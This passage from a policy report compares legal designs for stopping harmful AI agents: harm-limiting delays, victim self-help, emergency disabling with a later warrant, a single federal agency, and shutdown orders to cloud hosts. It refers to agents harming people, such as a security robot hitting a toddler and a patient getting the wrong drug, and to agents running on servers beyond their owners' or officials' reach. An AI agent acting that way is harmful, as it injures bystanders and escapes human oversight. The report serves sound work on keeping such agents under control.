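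The database covers only reported harms, so it probably omits cases where stopping a system prevented harm. And a system withdrawn after the harm was complete counts as not stopped. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California mall ran into a toddler and continued its patrol, but the mall took its robots out of service within days. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five harmful systems stayed in use.

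### Rival designs for a power to stop agents

One option is to create no new legal power. Hosts, developers and owners can already stop most agents that anyone can find, and the FBI can get a warrant for a known server. A new power could be abused, as critics feared after the June order, and wouldn't reach foreign machines. Governments could instead limit the damage. Perez suggests requiring delays before some of an agent's actions become final, so that a bank holds a large transfer and a deleted file stays recoverable. Those measures would help even if no one stopped the agent, but they wouldn't protect a patient who receives the wrong drug while a host's lawyers consider whether to suspend a customer.

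Wider self-help would let the hospital lawfully act on what it can already see. It would be the fastest design, since a victim would need nobody's approval. The July intrusion is strong evidence against it, because a counterattack by Hugging Face would have hit a bystander. Requiring a license, a bond and approved tools would exclude the most reckless defenders, but even a careful defender can't see who else is using a server.

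Congress could speed up the process and keep a judge involved by letting investigators disable an agent first and apply for a warrant soon afterward. There is a precedent in surveillance law. Under 18 U.S.C. 3125, designated officials can start recording signaling data without a court order during certain emergencies, including an ongoing attack on a protected computer, but must obtain an order within 48 hours. Disabling a program does more harm than recording where its traffic goes, so the new rule would need a higher threshold. It would also have to cover agents that nobody meant to release. The rule would help most when an agent is on a known server and the owner won't cooperate, but it wouldn't shorten the weeks of technical preparation that a large cleanup takes.

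A single federal agency would give the hospital one number to call and could build expertise that courts and police lack. Executive Order 14409 divides AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead. South Korea shows the danger of giving a shutdown power to every ministry. But Perez warns that a single authority would have to stay in contact with developers, hosts, chip makers and power companies, put their actions in the right order, and check that each stop had worked. The agency would also be an obvious target for political pressure, and its mistakes could affect the whole country.

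Orders to hosts would fill the gap the hospital faces. Perez proposes letting the responsible agency order cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would give reasons, spare other users as far as possible, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. It would also set conditions for restarting and name who could certify that the operator had met them. Companies would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine.

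This looks like the best of the five for an agent on a rented server. The people who know the machine would carry out the stop, and the official would not have to rely on export law or prove a crime. Congress would still have to decide who compensates a customer wrongly cut off, which Perez's proposal leaves open. If the government paid, hosts would have less reason to resist and officials would have more reason to check their evidence. An owner running the agent in a back office could ignore the order, so investigators would still need warrants. A host in a country that doesn't recognize the order could also leave its copy running.
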